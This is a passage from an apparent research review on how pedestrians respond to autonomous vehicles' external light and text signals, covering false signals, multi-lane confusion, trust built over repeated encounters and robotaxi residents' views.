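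The experiments in this section used white, cyan, green or magenta lights to signal braking or giving way, and the lights widened, pulsed or just came on. If manufacturers differed as much, a pedestrian who had learned one company's signal could misread another's. The International Organization for Standardization published a technical report on such signals in 2018, and Colley and colleagues want regulators to go further and adopt universal standards. One of their participants asked for the same thing, saying that different signals would be too confusing to learn.

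### Is a light needed if the car brakes clearly?

Critics of eHMIs can point out that pedestrians in ordinary traffic mostly cross without any signal from the driver. If an AV brakes early and visibly, pedestrians can cross in front of it the same way, so the car needs no new lights and nobody has to learn what they mean. A light can also fail or contradict the car's motion.

Colley and colleagues reply that slowing is ambiguous, since a car may slow because it is yielding, approaching cautiously or uncertain. Habibovic and colleagues give the example of an AV that slows before turning at a junction, which a pedestrian may mistake for yielding. An intent light that stays off in such cases could correct the mistake, but a brake light would come on whether the car was slowing to yield or to turn.

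A light can also show pedestrians what a car is going to do when its motion can't. The start of braking is hard to see from far away, and an intent light could come on before it. Once the car has stopped, a light could show that it is going to wait. In the parking garage, people's ratings showed that they felt safer in front of a stationary car when its light was on, which suggests that pedestrians would welcome this signal.

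A light can help, but it doesn't follow that it can replace good braking. In the Spanish experiment, average confidence was 5.3 out of 7 both when the car braked gently without the light and when it braked harder with it, so the light raised confidence roughly as much as starting to brake 20 m earlier. But people stepped out while the car was farther away when it braked gently without the light than when it braked harder with it, so earlier braking had more effect on crossing. A manufacturer that wants pedestrians to cross promptly should therefore get the braking right first, and use a light mainly for the moments before the car visibly slows and after it has stopped.

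## What happens when the signal and the motion disagree?

When an AV's light comes on before the car has visibly slowed, a pedestrian can't yet check it against the car's motion. The light may be faulty or meant for somebody else. Even a correct signal can endanger her if a car in the next lane isn't stopping.

### A light that came on by mistake

In a 2020 experiment, Kaleefathullah and colleagues showed people a false signal in the Leeds simulator. Each of the 60 participants faced 50 approaches by a car that came round a blind bend at 48 km/h. When the car was yielding, a thick white band of light pulsed around its roofline and grille. The researchers had made the band brighter after some people overlooked it in pilot tests.

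The consent form said that a lit band meant the car was yielding, while an unlit car might yield or drive on. This was true for the first 36 approaches. The car yielded with the light on in 18, yielded with the light off in six and drove past with the light off in 12. Half of the participants saw the light come on one second before the car began braking, and the other half saw it come on one second after.

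On the 37th approach, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept its speed. It was then 2.8 seconds from the participant, too close for her to cross the lane at a normal walking pace. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. Nearly everyone had paused at the edge of the road, and these 19 started to cross once the light came on. Some saw that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back. Others had already gone more than a metre into the road, and the simulated car hit them.

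The light was almost certainly the cause. In the 12 earlier approaches when the car moved the same way with its light off, only four people were on the road when it passed.

Following the light was also reasonable, since the researchers had told participants what it meant and it had been right 18 times. The 36% is a poor guide to how many people would step out on a real street, where a mistake could kill them and many would not notice the light or know what it meant. But if manufacturers teach the public what a light means, and it is nearly always right, pedestrians will have much the same reasons to follow it as these participants did.

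Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to mislead more people, because participants in that group had learned to go before the car slowed. But on the first failure, about 36% of each group were on the road (10 of the 28 people used to the early light and 9 of the 25 used to the late one). The first second of braking is hard to see, so people who had always seen the light after braking began had probably not learned to look for the braking. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the false signal came on at 38 m for everyone, which was closer than the early-light group was used to and farther away than the late-light group was.

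#### How much trust came back

Trust fell sharply when the signal failed. On a scale from 1 to 10, each group's average trust was between 1.6 and 2.4 in the two failures, and its average rating of risk was between 7.8 and 8.9. Both ratings recovered most of the way as soon as the light was correct again. In an earlier experiment that Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe, trust and perceived safety also dropped sharply when a car displayed a green walking figure while keeping its speed, or a "halt" symbol while stopping. Both recovered directly afterwards.

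In Leeds, the recovery was incomplete. Over the 12 approaches after the first failure, the early-light group trusted the car less, thought the situation was riskier and entered the road later than over the 12 approaches before it. The late-light group also entered the road later, but their drop in trust was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.057).

The 50th and last approach repeated the false signal. This time nobody in the early-light group was on the road when the car passed, but five of the 25 people in the late-light group were. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that people who saw the light early could wait to check that the car was slowing and still benefit from the signal. The late light left little time for checking. The explanation is plausible, but the difference comes from five people, and the researchers had predicted the opposite.

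No one in the early-light group was in the car's path during this last approach, yet their average rating of risk was at least 7.8. A false signal evidently alarms people even when it doesn't draw them into the road, so researchers can't tell from low trust alone how many people a signal has misled.

### Braking for a queue

A signal can mislead pedestrians even when the car's equipment works properly. In the headset experiment with cars queuing at a red light, Lee and colleagues also tested two signals, a slowly pulsing cyan band and flashing headlights, without explaining either to participants. Each signal began when the car started to brake, whether it was yielding to the participant or joining the queue. In Britain, drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, although traffic rules don't permit this use.

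The car yielded in 24 of the 30 approaches with each signal, so the signal was right four times out of five. Participants could in principle have told from the car's motion whether it would yield. When the car began braking 40 m away, τ̇ (the rate at which the time to arrival changes) was −0.46 if it was yielding and −0.66 if it was joining the queue, so only the yielding car was slowing enough to stop in time.

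The table shows how often people set off while the car was between 39 and 6 m away, after the early crossings and before the car had nearly stopped:

| | Car yielding | Car joining the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

Flashing headlights made people about one and a half times as likely to set off, whether the message was true or false. The unexplained band made no reliable difference. The simulated car hit participants 14 times while joining the queue, 11 of them with flashing headlights. Collisions occurred in about 6% of the approaches with misleading headlights, compared with under 1% for the other two conditions combined. Five people accounted for all 14 collisions and most participants were never hit, so the headlights seem to have endangered a few people repeatedly.

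Headlights are visible from farther away than the band, which could also explain why people responded to them sooner. But an earlier experiment found no jump in crossings at the point where the band became visible, so Lee and colleagues think that familiarity matters too. The white band in the 2020 experiment was new to everyone, but the researchers had explained it, and it led people to step into the road. People apparently have to understand a signal before it can mislead them, so teaching them what it means also makes its errors more dangerous.

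People became more careful. Thirteen of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of the three sets of 30 approaches, though there were too few collisions to test statistically whether they became rarer with practice. Over time, people tended either to cross at once while the gap was long or not to cross at all, and they waited longer when the car was yielding with its headlights flashing. Lee and colleagues point to a similar adjustment outside the laboratory. In a study of drivers in Malaysia, where turn indicators are often unreliable, people judged other drivers' intentions more from the car's motion, whereas British drivers relied heavily on the indicators.

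### Which cue do people follow?

In both Leeds experiments, people had to act within a few seconds, and most did not follow the false signal. Experiments that combine each kind of motion with each kind of signal can show more exactly how much people rely on each.

Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, showed 149 people online videos of a small car or a bus approaching at 30 km/h in a space without marked right of way. The vehicle either braked or kept its speed. Its light band was absent, lit steadily to show that it was driving itself, or began to pulse at 25 m to show that it was yielding. Participants knew what the lights meant. Each clip ended when the vehicle was 11 m away, and they rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7. These are the averages for the two vehicles together:

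| | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Keeping its speed | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

When the vehicle kept its speed, the pulsing light was a false signal, but it still raised willingness to cross by about as much as when the vehicle braked. People were nearly as willing to cross in front of a vehicle that showed the light without slowing as in front of one that slowed without the light. Trust followed the same pattern, and the light's effect on it did not differ reliably between braking and non-braking vehicles. The false signal even raised ratings of how much the vehicle's behaviour contributed to safety.

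Neither cue clearly had more influence on average, but individuals differed a great deal. When the light was false, willingness to cross correlated strongly with how much people said the light had helped them decide (0.81 for the car and 0.73 for the bus), but only weakly with how much they said the motion had helped (0.24 and 0.30). The average of 3.5 therefore seems to combine people who followed the light with people who ignored it.

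These participants were not necessarily careless. At the end of the clip, the vehicle was 11 m away and travelling at 30 km/h. It could still have stopped within that distance by braking at about 3.2 m/s², less hard than its final braking in the clips where it yielded. A pedestrian who believed the light could reasonably have expected it to start braking at any moment. Stepping out would still have been unwise, because the vehicle was only 1.3 seconds away.

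Vehicle size had little effect on willingness to cross or trust. Participants thought the bus more threatening and more dangerous than the car, but their average willingness to cross was 3.45 for the bus and 3.59 for the car, and trust did not differ reliably. Size also did not change the effect of a false signal. A bus with a faulty light might therefore lead about as many people to step into its path as a small car with the same fault, and it would probably injure them more seriously.

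#### Real cars and late braking

Pedestrians may rely more on motion when the car is real. Lau and colleagues report that Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2020) found that when a car's motion contradicted its light, people based their willingness to cross mainly on the motion. But the participants did not actually cross.

In Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), *From Visions to Reality*, 43 people crossed in front of a real vehicle with a hidden driver on a test track in Braunschweig. The car approached at 30 km/h and began to brake either 27.5 m away or, more sharply, 20 m away. In some approaches, it signalled that it was yielding with a cyan band that began to pulse at 27.5 m, regardless of when it braked. When the car braked late, the signal therefore began about 0.9 seconds before the car started to slow.

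Seven of the 43 set off during that interval, relying on the light alone. They were in no danger, because the car then stopped as the light had indicated. The researchers had shown everyone how the light worked and asked them to cross as soon as they recognised that the car was yielding, so the seven were sensibly following instructions. A different fault in the car could have left them in its path.

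Trust, rated from 1 to 7, was 5.84 when the pulsing light and the braking began together and 5.23 when the braking came later. Without a light, trust did not differ reliably between early and late braking (5.14 and 5.00). People seem to have minded late braking mainly when a light had led them to expect the car to be slowing already.

A missing signal can also make a car seem less safe. When the band stayed lit without pulsing as the car stopped, participants rated the car's behaviour as less safe than when it had no light (4.42 compared with 4.88). Lau and colleagues suggest that people were waiting for the band to pulse.

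#### When the braking is ambiguous

Signals that completely contradict a car's motion should be rare if AVs work well, but ambiguous braking will be common. Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, showed 23 people in their twenties videos of a car slowing from 50 km/h. It braked gently throughout, braked late and hard, or slowed early and then kept up a fairly high speed before braking hard. In half the videos, a screen on the grille displayed "Please cross" in green Chinese characters. Participants swiped up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross rose or fell.

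The text made participants more willing to cross and reduced their anxiety and perceived risk with every style of braking. It also made the braking style matter less. Its effect was strong when the car slowed early and then stayed fast, a pattern that participants said had left them unsure whether the car was still yielding.

All the cars stopped, so the text was always right and the added confidence was justified. But a signal that makes people less sensitive to how a car is braking could be dangerous when the signal is wrong. Late, hard braking may indicate a problem, and a pedestrian reassured by the text could miss that warning.

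#### Older pedestrians

Most of these participants were young adults. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) studied how both younger and older people respond when an eHMI malfunctions. Earlier research gave no clear expectation, because older people are less inclined to use new technology but may rely on it too much once they do. The older participants rated the eHMI more favourably than the younger ones in all conditions. Participants considered the car's movements as well as the eHMI.

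A favourable opinion doesn't show that older people would step out in front of a car with a false signal. But if they did, they would be at greater risk, because many walk more slowly and would have less chance of getting out of the way.

### Signals from another lane

On a road with several lanes, two cars can each behave and signal correctly but together mislead a pedestrian. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* with 45 people aged 20 to 28, who wore eye-tracking headsets and crossed a virtual street. Two lanes of AVs approached at 14 km/h, four seconds apart, and only the cars in one lane yielded.

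The cars in each lane had no display, one that described the car ("Braking" or "Driving"), or one that instructed the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). A person who saw "Walk" on a yielding car might pay too little attention to the lane where the cars weren't stopping. The researchers counted a person as misled if she spent unusually little time both looking at the non-yielding cars and waiting before she crossed in front of them. They judged what was unusual by comparison with approaches in which the yielding car had no display.

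| Signal on the yielding cars | Non-yielding cars: no display | Non-yielding cars: "Driving" | Non-yielding cars: "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk", in the far lane | 53% | 9% | 47% |
| "Braking", in the far lane | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| "Walk", in the near lane | 42% | 4% | 4% |
| "Braking", in the near lane | 16% | 29% | 31% |

The most misleading combination was a "Walk" sign on the far side of the road while unmarked cars drove past on the near side. It misled 24 of the 45 participants, by the study's measure, while "Braking" in the same position misled only five. A pedestrian can easily take "Walk" as permission to cross the whole road because it doesn't specify which lane is safe, whereas "Braking" plainly describes one car.

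Some of the other results are harder to explain. A "Stop" sign on the near-lane cars hardly reduced the effect of "Walk" in the far lane, yet "Driving" reduced it greatly. Perhaps people who saw two opposite instructions followed one of them. When the near-lane cars yielded with a "Braking" sign, a display in the far lane seemed to make matters worse. Each percentage comes from just 45 crossings, so the detailed pattern may not replicate.

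A person could be "misled" in this sense without being in danger, because the cars were slow and someone who judged a gap quickly and correctly could still meet the definition. But the measure does capture at least some real risk, since the crossings that met the definition also had more close calls, in which a car reached a person's path less than 1.5 seconds after they had left it.

Displays also changed where people looked. When no car had a display, 17% of the time people spent looking at cars before crossing went to those in the far lane. When only the far-lane cars had displays, that share rose to 27% if the displays told pedestrians what to do and 34% if they described the car itself. More attention to the far lane went with more close calls in the near lane, although looking at the far lane isn't bad in itself, because pedestrians have to cross it too.

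Pedestrians waited an average of 11.7 seconds when neither lane had displays and 7.6 to 9.5 seconds when only one lane did. With displays in both lanes, they waited 13 to 15 seconds and reported a greater mental load. Despite waiting longer, they cleared the near lane with less time to spare, an average of 1.2 to 1.9 seconds compared with 2.6 without displays. People who trusted AVs and eHMIs more had more close calls in the near lane, but not in the far one. Those who said they understood eHMIs well had fewer.

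Participants nevertheless rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions. An instruction is quicker to act on, which helps when there is only one car. But on a road with two lanes, it can encourage people to cross before they have checked the other lane.

### Preventing false signals

The 2020 experiment gives little support for briefly delaying the light, as a remedy, so that braking is visible first. A light that came on one second after braking began misled as many people at the first failure as one that came on a second before. A longer delay would make the braking easier to see, but by then the light would add little.

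A front brake light can't come on while the car keeps its speed, so it would have prevented the failure in Leeds and the 0.9-second gap in Braunschweig. But pedestrians would lose the early signal that led participants in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' study to enter the road sooner and helped them understand what the car was doing.

A front brake light reliably shows that the car is braking, but it could still mislead people when the car brakes for a queue, as the flashing headlights did. A light that comes on only when the car is yielding avoids this and gives people more information, but the car's software could turn it on by mistake.

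#### Saying that the car won't stop

An AV could also signal that it isn't yielding. *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2022) used a video experiment with 25 people to compare an eHMI that showed this explicitly with one that left people to infer it. Both worked better than having no eHMI, and in ambiguous situations people made crossing decisions about equally well with either.

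Participants tended to prefer an explicit message at all times, as long as it looked clearly different from the message for yielding. The experiment had only 25 participants, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the explicit version. The Dresden video experiment also suggests that the absence of a signal can be enough for pedestrians to infer that a car isn't yielding, since an unlit light made a failure to yield more noticeable once people knew the system. On a street where many cars have no eHMI, however, a pedestrian can't tell whether an unlit car has its eHMI switched off or doesn't have one.

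The results from the two-lane street strengthen the case for an explicit message. When the cars that weren't yielding displayed "Driving", the share of people misled by "Walk" in the other lane fell from 53% to 9% or from 42% to 4%, depending on the lane. People waited longer when both lanes had displays, but this is a small drawback if they use the time to check both lanes. Leaving out instructions such as "Walk" would reduce the risk further.

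A non-yielding message wouldn't help with the fault staged in Leeds. If software wrongly turns on the yielding signal, it will presumably also turn off the non-yielding one. The car's emergency braking might still prevent or soften a collision, but only if the car detects early enough that the pedestrian is stepping out.

#### Teaching people to check

Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a light may be meant for someone else, such as a person at a crossing farther down the road. The evidence that this would work is indirect. People in both Leeds experiments became more cautious after seeing a wrong signal, so they can learn to check signals against the car's motion. But they learned from simulated collisions and near misses, which are much more memorable than a leaflet. None of these experiments compared people who had been given such a warning with people who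 had not.

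## How does trust change with repeated encounters?

Participants in the Leeds experiments grew more careful after signals misled them. A pedestrian in a city with robotaxis may cross in front of them hundreds of times without anything going wrong, and her trust will probably grow. Whether that added trust is justified depends on how much she can learn about the cars from those crossings.

### What a safe encounter is evidence of

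Suppose a pedestrian has never met an AV and thinks it equally likely that AVs always stop for people or that they stop only half the time. If they stop half the time, the chance of five stops in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. After five encounters in which an AV had to stop and did, the odds are therefore 32 to 1 that AVs always stop. A pedestrian needs only a few encounters like these to be fairly sure that AVs don't fail to stop half the time.

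A pedestrian needs far more encounters to tell a good car from a mediocre one. A car that fails to stop once in 100 encounters still has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of stopping 30 times in a row. She would need about 300 safe encounters to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and even that rate would be very dangerous to someone who crossed in front of the car every day. Her trust should therefore rise quickly over the first few encounters and slowly after that.

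This arithmetic holds only if the encounters are similar. Three hundred crossings at the same zebra crossing in daylight are weak evidence of how the car behaves at dusk or when someone steps out from behind a parked van.

What a pedestrian learns also depends on when she crosses. If she goes when the car is nine seconds away, she doesn't find out whether it would have stopped for her. If she always waits until it is stationary, she learns mainly that a stopped car won't move off while she crosses. Someone who distrusts driverless cars may therefore have few encounters that could change her mind.

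### Twenty minutes among robotaxis

In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied how trust changes on a public road in China where commercial robotaxis operate. Thirty-three local people, all but two of them under 35, crossed a two-way street on a zebra crossing about 15 m long, without traffic lights. Buses, trucks, human-driven cars and robotaxis used the street, and the company Pony.ai also supplied an AV that drove through repeatedly. Each AV had a roof light showing that it was driving itself.

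The researchers asked participants to cross as many times as they could in 20 minutes, judging for themselves when it was safe. Participants completed a trust questionnaire before and after. They also answered questions about their habits as pedestrians and, after crossing, about their feelings towards AVs.

Chang and colleagues report that trust rose, but their text and table give no average ratings, so the size of the rise is hard to judge. People reported more trust if they scored higher on a scale called Interaction, which includes how safe they feel crossing in front of a driverless car. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.69 points more trust before the crossings and 0.82 points more afterwards.

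The researchers suggest that the AVs performed as these people had expected, which strengthened the effect of their earlier impressions. But participants answered the Interaction questions only after crossing, at about the same time as the second trust questionnaire. Anyone who had just had a good experience would probably answer both favourably, which could strengthen the link even if earlier impressions had no effect.

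#### Why error-prone pedestrians trusted the cars more

People who reported more crossing errors, such as crossing without checking the traffic, trusted AVs more, as did people who were less inclined to give way to vehicles. Chang and colleagues attribute both results to how the AVs behaved. When someone made a mistake, the AV always responded safely, so the person saw evidence that it was reliable. People who let cars go first saw less of this evidence.

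The results don't fit this account well, though it is plausible. If the safe responses during those 20 minutes had caused the difference, error-prone people should have gained more trust than others between the two questionnaires. The researchers included this effect in their first model but removed it because it was not significant. The remaining model showed a difference in trust across both questionnaires, including the one from before the crossings.

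Error-prone people may worry less about any traffic. They may also have learned to trust AVs before the experiment. Chang and colleagues write that participants had no previous experience of the AV, but the participants lived near an area where robotaxis were already operating, so some had probably crossed in front of one.

#### Did the crossings raise trust?

The effect of time was not statistically significant in the final model (p = 0.2), but this doesn't show that trust stayed the same. When a model also lets the effect of time vary with the Interaction score, the coefficient for time normally describes someone with a score of zero, which is impossible on this 1 to 7 scale. A direct comparison of average trust before and after would show whether it changed, but the paper doesn't report one.

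The table row for that variation is also inconsistent. For a single coefficient, F should equal the square of the coefficient divided by its standard error. The printed coefficient of −0.31 and standard error of 0.34 give an F of about 0.8, but the table lists 7.26. The other rows roughly fit the rule. A misprint is the most likely explanation, since the two slopes in the text differ by 0.13, which is 0.31 with its digits swapped. With a coefficient of that size, a standard error of about 0.05 would give the printed F.

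If the slope did rise by 0.13, the printed coefficient for time (−0.56) would mean that trust rose only among people who scored above about 4.3 on the Interaction scale and fell among the rest. The table is faulty, so this may be reading too much into it. The researchers also selected from 19 possible effects using data from only 33 people, and effects selected this way often turn out smaller in later studies.

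Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the AVs, because the study had no control group. People who spend 20 minutes on one crossing get to know the road, the traffic and the task, so the participants might have become just as confident among human-driven cars. They had also heard an introduction to the Pony.ai car before the first questionnaire and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

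People were told to cross as often as possible, so they had far more encounters in 20 minutes than they normally would, and the instruction may have made them bolder. Pony.ai helped to dispatch the vehicles, so a company with an interest in the result had some influence over which cars people met. The researchers declare no conflict of interest, and nothing in the paper suggests that the company changed how the cars drove. The researchers described the Pony.ai car as fully unmanned, but a safety driver sat in the front. Although he never intervened, his presence may have reassured people.

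The study at least took place in real traffic, but it is weak evidence that crossing among robotaxis raised people's trust.

### Feeling safe closer to the car

An experiment in Darmstadt included the comparison with ordinary cars that the robotaxi study lacks. Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022), in *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, tested people aged 21 to 26 on three days within five days and analysed results from 17 of them. In each session, participants first faced a car with a visible driver and then the same car with its driver hidden in a seat costume. The car approached at 20 km/h and either drove past or began braking 22 m away. Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross, but did not actually cross.

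The table shows the average share of the car's approach, from 40 m to 2 m away, for which they held it down:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AV", yielding | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Ordinary car, yielding | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| "AV", not yielding | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| Ordinary car, not yielding | 46% | 47% | 48% |

The rise was statistically significant for the yielding ordinary car but not for the yielding AV (p = 0.087). The ordinary car always came first, so its score on the first day was probably low partly because people were still getting used to the task. If confidence can grow this much in front of an ordinary car, a rise in trust after 20 minutes among robotaxis may have nothing to do with automation.

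Reassuringly, people grew no more willing to cross in front of cars that drove past, so with experience, how safe they felt still depended on what the car was doing.

How safe participants felt also depended on the car's distance. Ten participants saw a car with lights that signalled its awareness and intent as well as its driving mode. By the third day, they felt safe in every recorded trial once the yielding car was less than 10 m away. The seven who saw only a driving-mode light still had doubts, especially when the car was about 5 m away. Joisten and colleagues conclude that the signals help most when the car is close and slow, which is also when pedestrians might want a wave from a driver. But this pattern comes from graphs of two very small groups, and statistical tests found no reliable difference between the groups.

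Joisten and colleagues cite only one earlier experiment of this kind, a three-session video study by Faas, Kao and Baumann (2020). Its participants also decided faster, felt safer and became more confident about crossing.

### Learning what a light means

Experience can teach pedestrians to read a car's signals as well as to trust the car. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, compared how quickly people learn a new signal and a familiar one. Forty people in the Leeds simulator each chose 144 times whether to cross between two cars. When the second car braked to let them cross, it gave a signal half the time. Twenty people saw the familiar signal, flashing headlights, and the other 20 saw the new one, a pulsing cyan band. The researchers explained neither signal. Cars that kept their speed never gave one, so a signal always meant that the car was yielding.

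The trials came in three blocks, each with 12 signals. The table shows how many seconds people took to set off in front of a braking car after the first car had passed, averaging the published figures over all speeds and gaps:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlights group, car flashing | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Headlights group, no signal | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Light-band group, band pulsing | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
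| Light-band group, no signal | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

People understood the headlights at once. The band made no difference in the first block, but afterwards it saved people about a quarter of a second. As the experiment went on, both groups also set off sooner when the cars gave no signal, so a large part of what they learned was how these cars braked.

If people need about a dozen encounters to learn what an unexplained light means, short experiments will underestimate its effect. In the test-track study by Horn and colleagues, lights did not affect when people felt safe to cross, but each person saw an unexplained light in only six of the crossing trials.

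An explanation can replace repeated encounters. *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment with 30 people. A strip under the windscreen lit up when the car was yielding, and the bright segment moved to match the pedestrian's position. Half of the participants first watched a three-minute video explaining the light. For them, the light raised trust from the first trial, and they signalled that they felt safe to cross 1.35 seconds sooner with it than without it. The others signalled 0.48 seconds sooner with the light, which had almost no effect on their trust at first but a growing effect in later trials.

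The light's effect grew more from falling trust in cars without it than from rising trust in cars with it. According to the model's coefficients, with each trial, people who had not seen the video trusted a yielding car with the light about 0.10 points more on a seven-point scale, and a yielding car without it about 0.14 points less. As they learned what the light meant, they seem to have become suspicious of cars that didn't show it. This loss of trust was mistaken, because those cars yielded too.

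Participants also completed a longer questionnaire about trust in the vehicle, once halfway through the experiment and once at the end. Their scores did not change. This fits the idea that early encounters matter most, although 30 people are too few to rule out a small change.

#### Agreeing with the sign

*Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop* (Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad, 2020) shows why it is important to ask what people have learned. In about half an hour, 20 students in Israel judged 108 still images of a driverless car by pressing a key for "safe to cross" or "not safe to cross". The car was 9 or 20 m away. In most of the images, a green or red sign on its roof showed either advice, such as "Cross", or what the car was doing, such as "Slowing".

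Hochman and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it disagreed with the sign, and overall 25% of answers did. Errors became less common over the session for every combination of colour and distance, and people answered faster and looked at the sign fewer times. The researchers call this a learning effect and find it encouraging.

But many of the errors were sensible. Of the 20 images that people most often got "wrong", 18 showed a green sign on a car only 9 m away, and people who stayed on the kerb were relying on the distance. Because the images were still, participants never saw whether the car went on to stop. They came to agree with the signs more without any evidence that the signs were reliable. They may have worked out what unfamiliar symbols meant, or just done what they thought the task required. Hochman and colleagues warn that people could lose the skill of judging distance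 if they come to rely on signs alone.

### Calibration or complacency?

A pedestrian's trust may grow because she has learned how well AVs perform (calibration) or because she has stopped checking after nothing has gone wrong so far (complacency). In either case, she would give higher trust ratings, decide faster and look less. Looking less doesn't prove complacency, since someone with good reason to trust a car has less need to check it. But a glance takes almost no effort and a mistake could kill her, so even very strong evidence that AVs are safe would hardly justify crossing without looking.

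The best evidence for calibration comes from comparing two Leeds experiments that used the same two signals without explaining them to participants. In the first, the signals were always right, and people set off sooner as the trials went on. In the later headset experiment by Lee and colleagues, the signals also came on when the car was braking for a queue. Over time, people in that experiment set off later in front of a yielding car with a signal and sooner in front of one without. They seem to have adjusted to how reliable the signals were.

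Participants who had no collisions showed much the same change in how they crossed in front of cars joining the queue, so they did not have to be hit to learn this. However, the two experiments differed in equipment and traffic as well as reliability. People could adjust only because one signal in five was misleading. As AVs become more reliable, pedestrians will have fewer chances to learn about their failures from experience. If a signal on a real AV were wrong once in 10,000 times, most pedestrians would never see it fail.

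People can also learn things from experience that are true only of the cars they have met. Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022), in *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, put 18 people beside a virtual road with an endless stream of AVs travelling at 50 km/h, less than three seconds apart. Every car signalled that it would not yield, but stopped if someone stepped out. Over three attempts, participants trusted the cars more and crossed faster. Their trust was justified in the simulation, but a real car at 50 km/h needs about 12 m to stop even when it brakes hard.

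None of these studies can fully separate calibration from complacency, because none varied how reliable the cars were while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning people to AVs that always stop, fail to stop once in 20 encounters, or fail once in five, with the same number of encounters for everyone. If people calibrated their trust, they would end up trusting the less reliable cars less. If trust rose equally in all the groups, the rise would be due to familiarity alone.

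In the same experiment, researchers could vary how many safe encounters people have before the first failure, say five or 50, and record whether they look at the car and how soon they step back. Kaleefathullah and colleagues gave everyone the same 36 approaches before the first false signal, so we can't tell from their result whether a long run of correct signals makes people easier to mislead. Researchers could also move the last few encounters to dusk or to a road with parked vans. A pedestrian with well-calibrated trust would be more careful there, because her earlier encounters took place under different conditions.

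These experiments would need a simulator. To study encounters on real streets, researchers could survey residents before a robotaxi service starts and again several months later, using a similar district without robotaxis as a control. They would need to analyse passengers separately from people who only meet the cars on foot, because riding in a robotaxi may change trust too.

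## How dangerous do people who live among driverless cars think they are?

Most participants in the experiments so far had never met a driverless car on an ordinary street, but people in San Francisco, Phoenix and several other American cities now meet robotaxis in daily life. Researchers and pollsters have asked these residents whether they trust the cars, feel safe near them or want them in the city. Few have asked how likely residents think a collision is, so most of the evidence on perceived accident risk is indirect.

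### What 52 residents said

In *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people in US cities where driverless cars operate. They recruited seven through a Reddit forum about self-driving cars, two through those people's contacts and the other 43 through an agency. They screened out anyone who never encountered a driverless car. Of the 34 who said how often they encountered the cars on foot, about three quarters encountered them at least once a week. The group also included people who mostly drove, cycled or rode in driverless cars, and the paper doesn't report their answers separately.

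Participants answered open questions over Zoom, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes, using ChatGPT to look for any they had missed. Each person counted once towards a theme, however often they came back to it. These are the counts that bear most on risk:

| What participants described | People (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Feeling unsafe, or less safe than around human drivers | 25 |
| Feeling safe, or safer than around human drivers | 20 |
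| Never having had an unsafe encounter with an AV | 22 |
| Feeling stressed, nervous, afraid or surprised | 10 |
| Being unsure whether the AV had detected them | 20 |
| An AV getting stuck or blocking traffic | 27 |
| An AV stopping for someone | 21 |
| An AV keeping its pace and hitting or nearly hitting someone | 8 |
| An AV stopping suddenly and then moving off again | 7 |

Opinion was divided. Nearly as many people felt safe as felt unsafe, and 19 expressed trust in AVs while 19 expressed distrust.

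The same person can appear in several rows. One participant said that AVs had stopped "time and time again" and that crossing in front of them was no longer a concern. That participant also described jogging across a side street about a month earlier when a car turned into it without slowing. A near miss evidently doesn't always outweigh many safe crossings.

The questions also affected the counts. The interviewers asked everyone to think of an encounter in which they had felt unsafe, which probably prompted many of the 25 mentions of feeling unsafe, as well as the 22 statements that no such encounter had happened. They also asked whether the AV had communicated that it had seen the participant, which could make someone wonder for the first time whether the AV had detected them.

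Some of the stories were not about driverless cars. One person who described a collision or near miss had been hit from behind on a freeway by a Tesla whose driver was asleep. The Tesla was using a partially automated system (Level 2), which a person must supervise, so at most seven of the eight accounts in that row are purely about cars that drive themselves without supervision.

The sample probably leans towards people who are comfortable with AVs. Some came from a forum for enthusiasts, and 37 of the 45 who gave their education had a university degree. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a national survey of 8,567 adults from February and March 2026. People with a graduate degree were roughly three times as likely to feel comfortable in and around AVs as people with a high-school education or less. If the same pattern holds for the interviewees, a broader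 group of residents might feel less safe than these 52 did.

#### Safer on average, frightening up close

When asked about benefits and risks, 32 of the 52 people mentioned that AVs could make roads safer, and 30 mentioned worries about malfunctions or how the cars would cope with difficult roads and weather, so at least ten mentioned both. A pedestrian may believe that AVs cause fewer crashes than human drivers and still fear that the one in front of her hasn't detected her.

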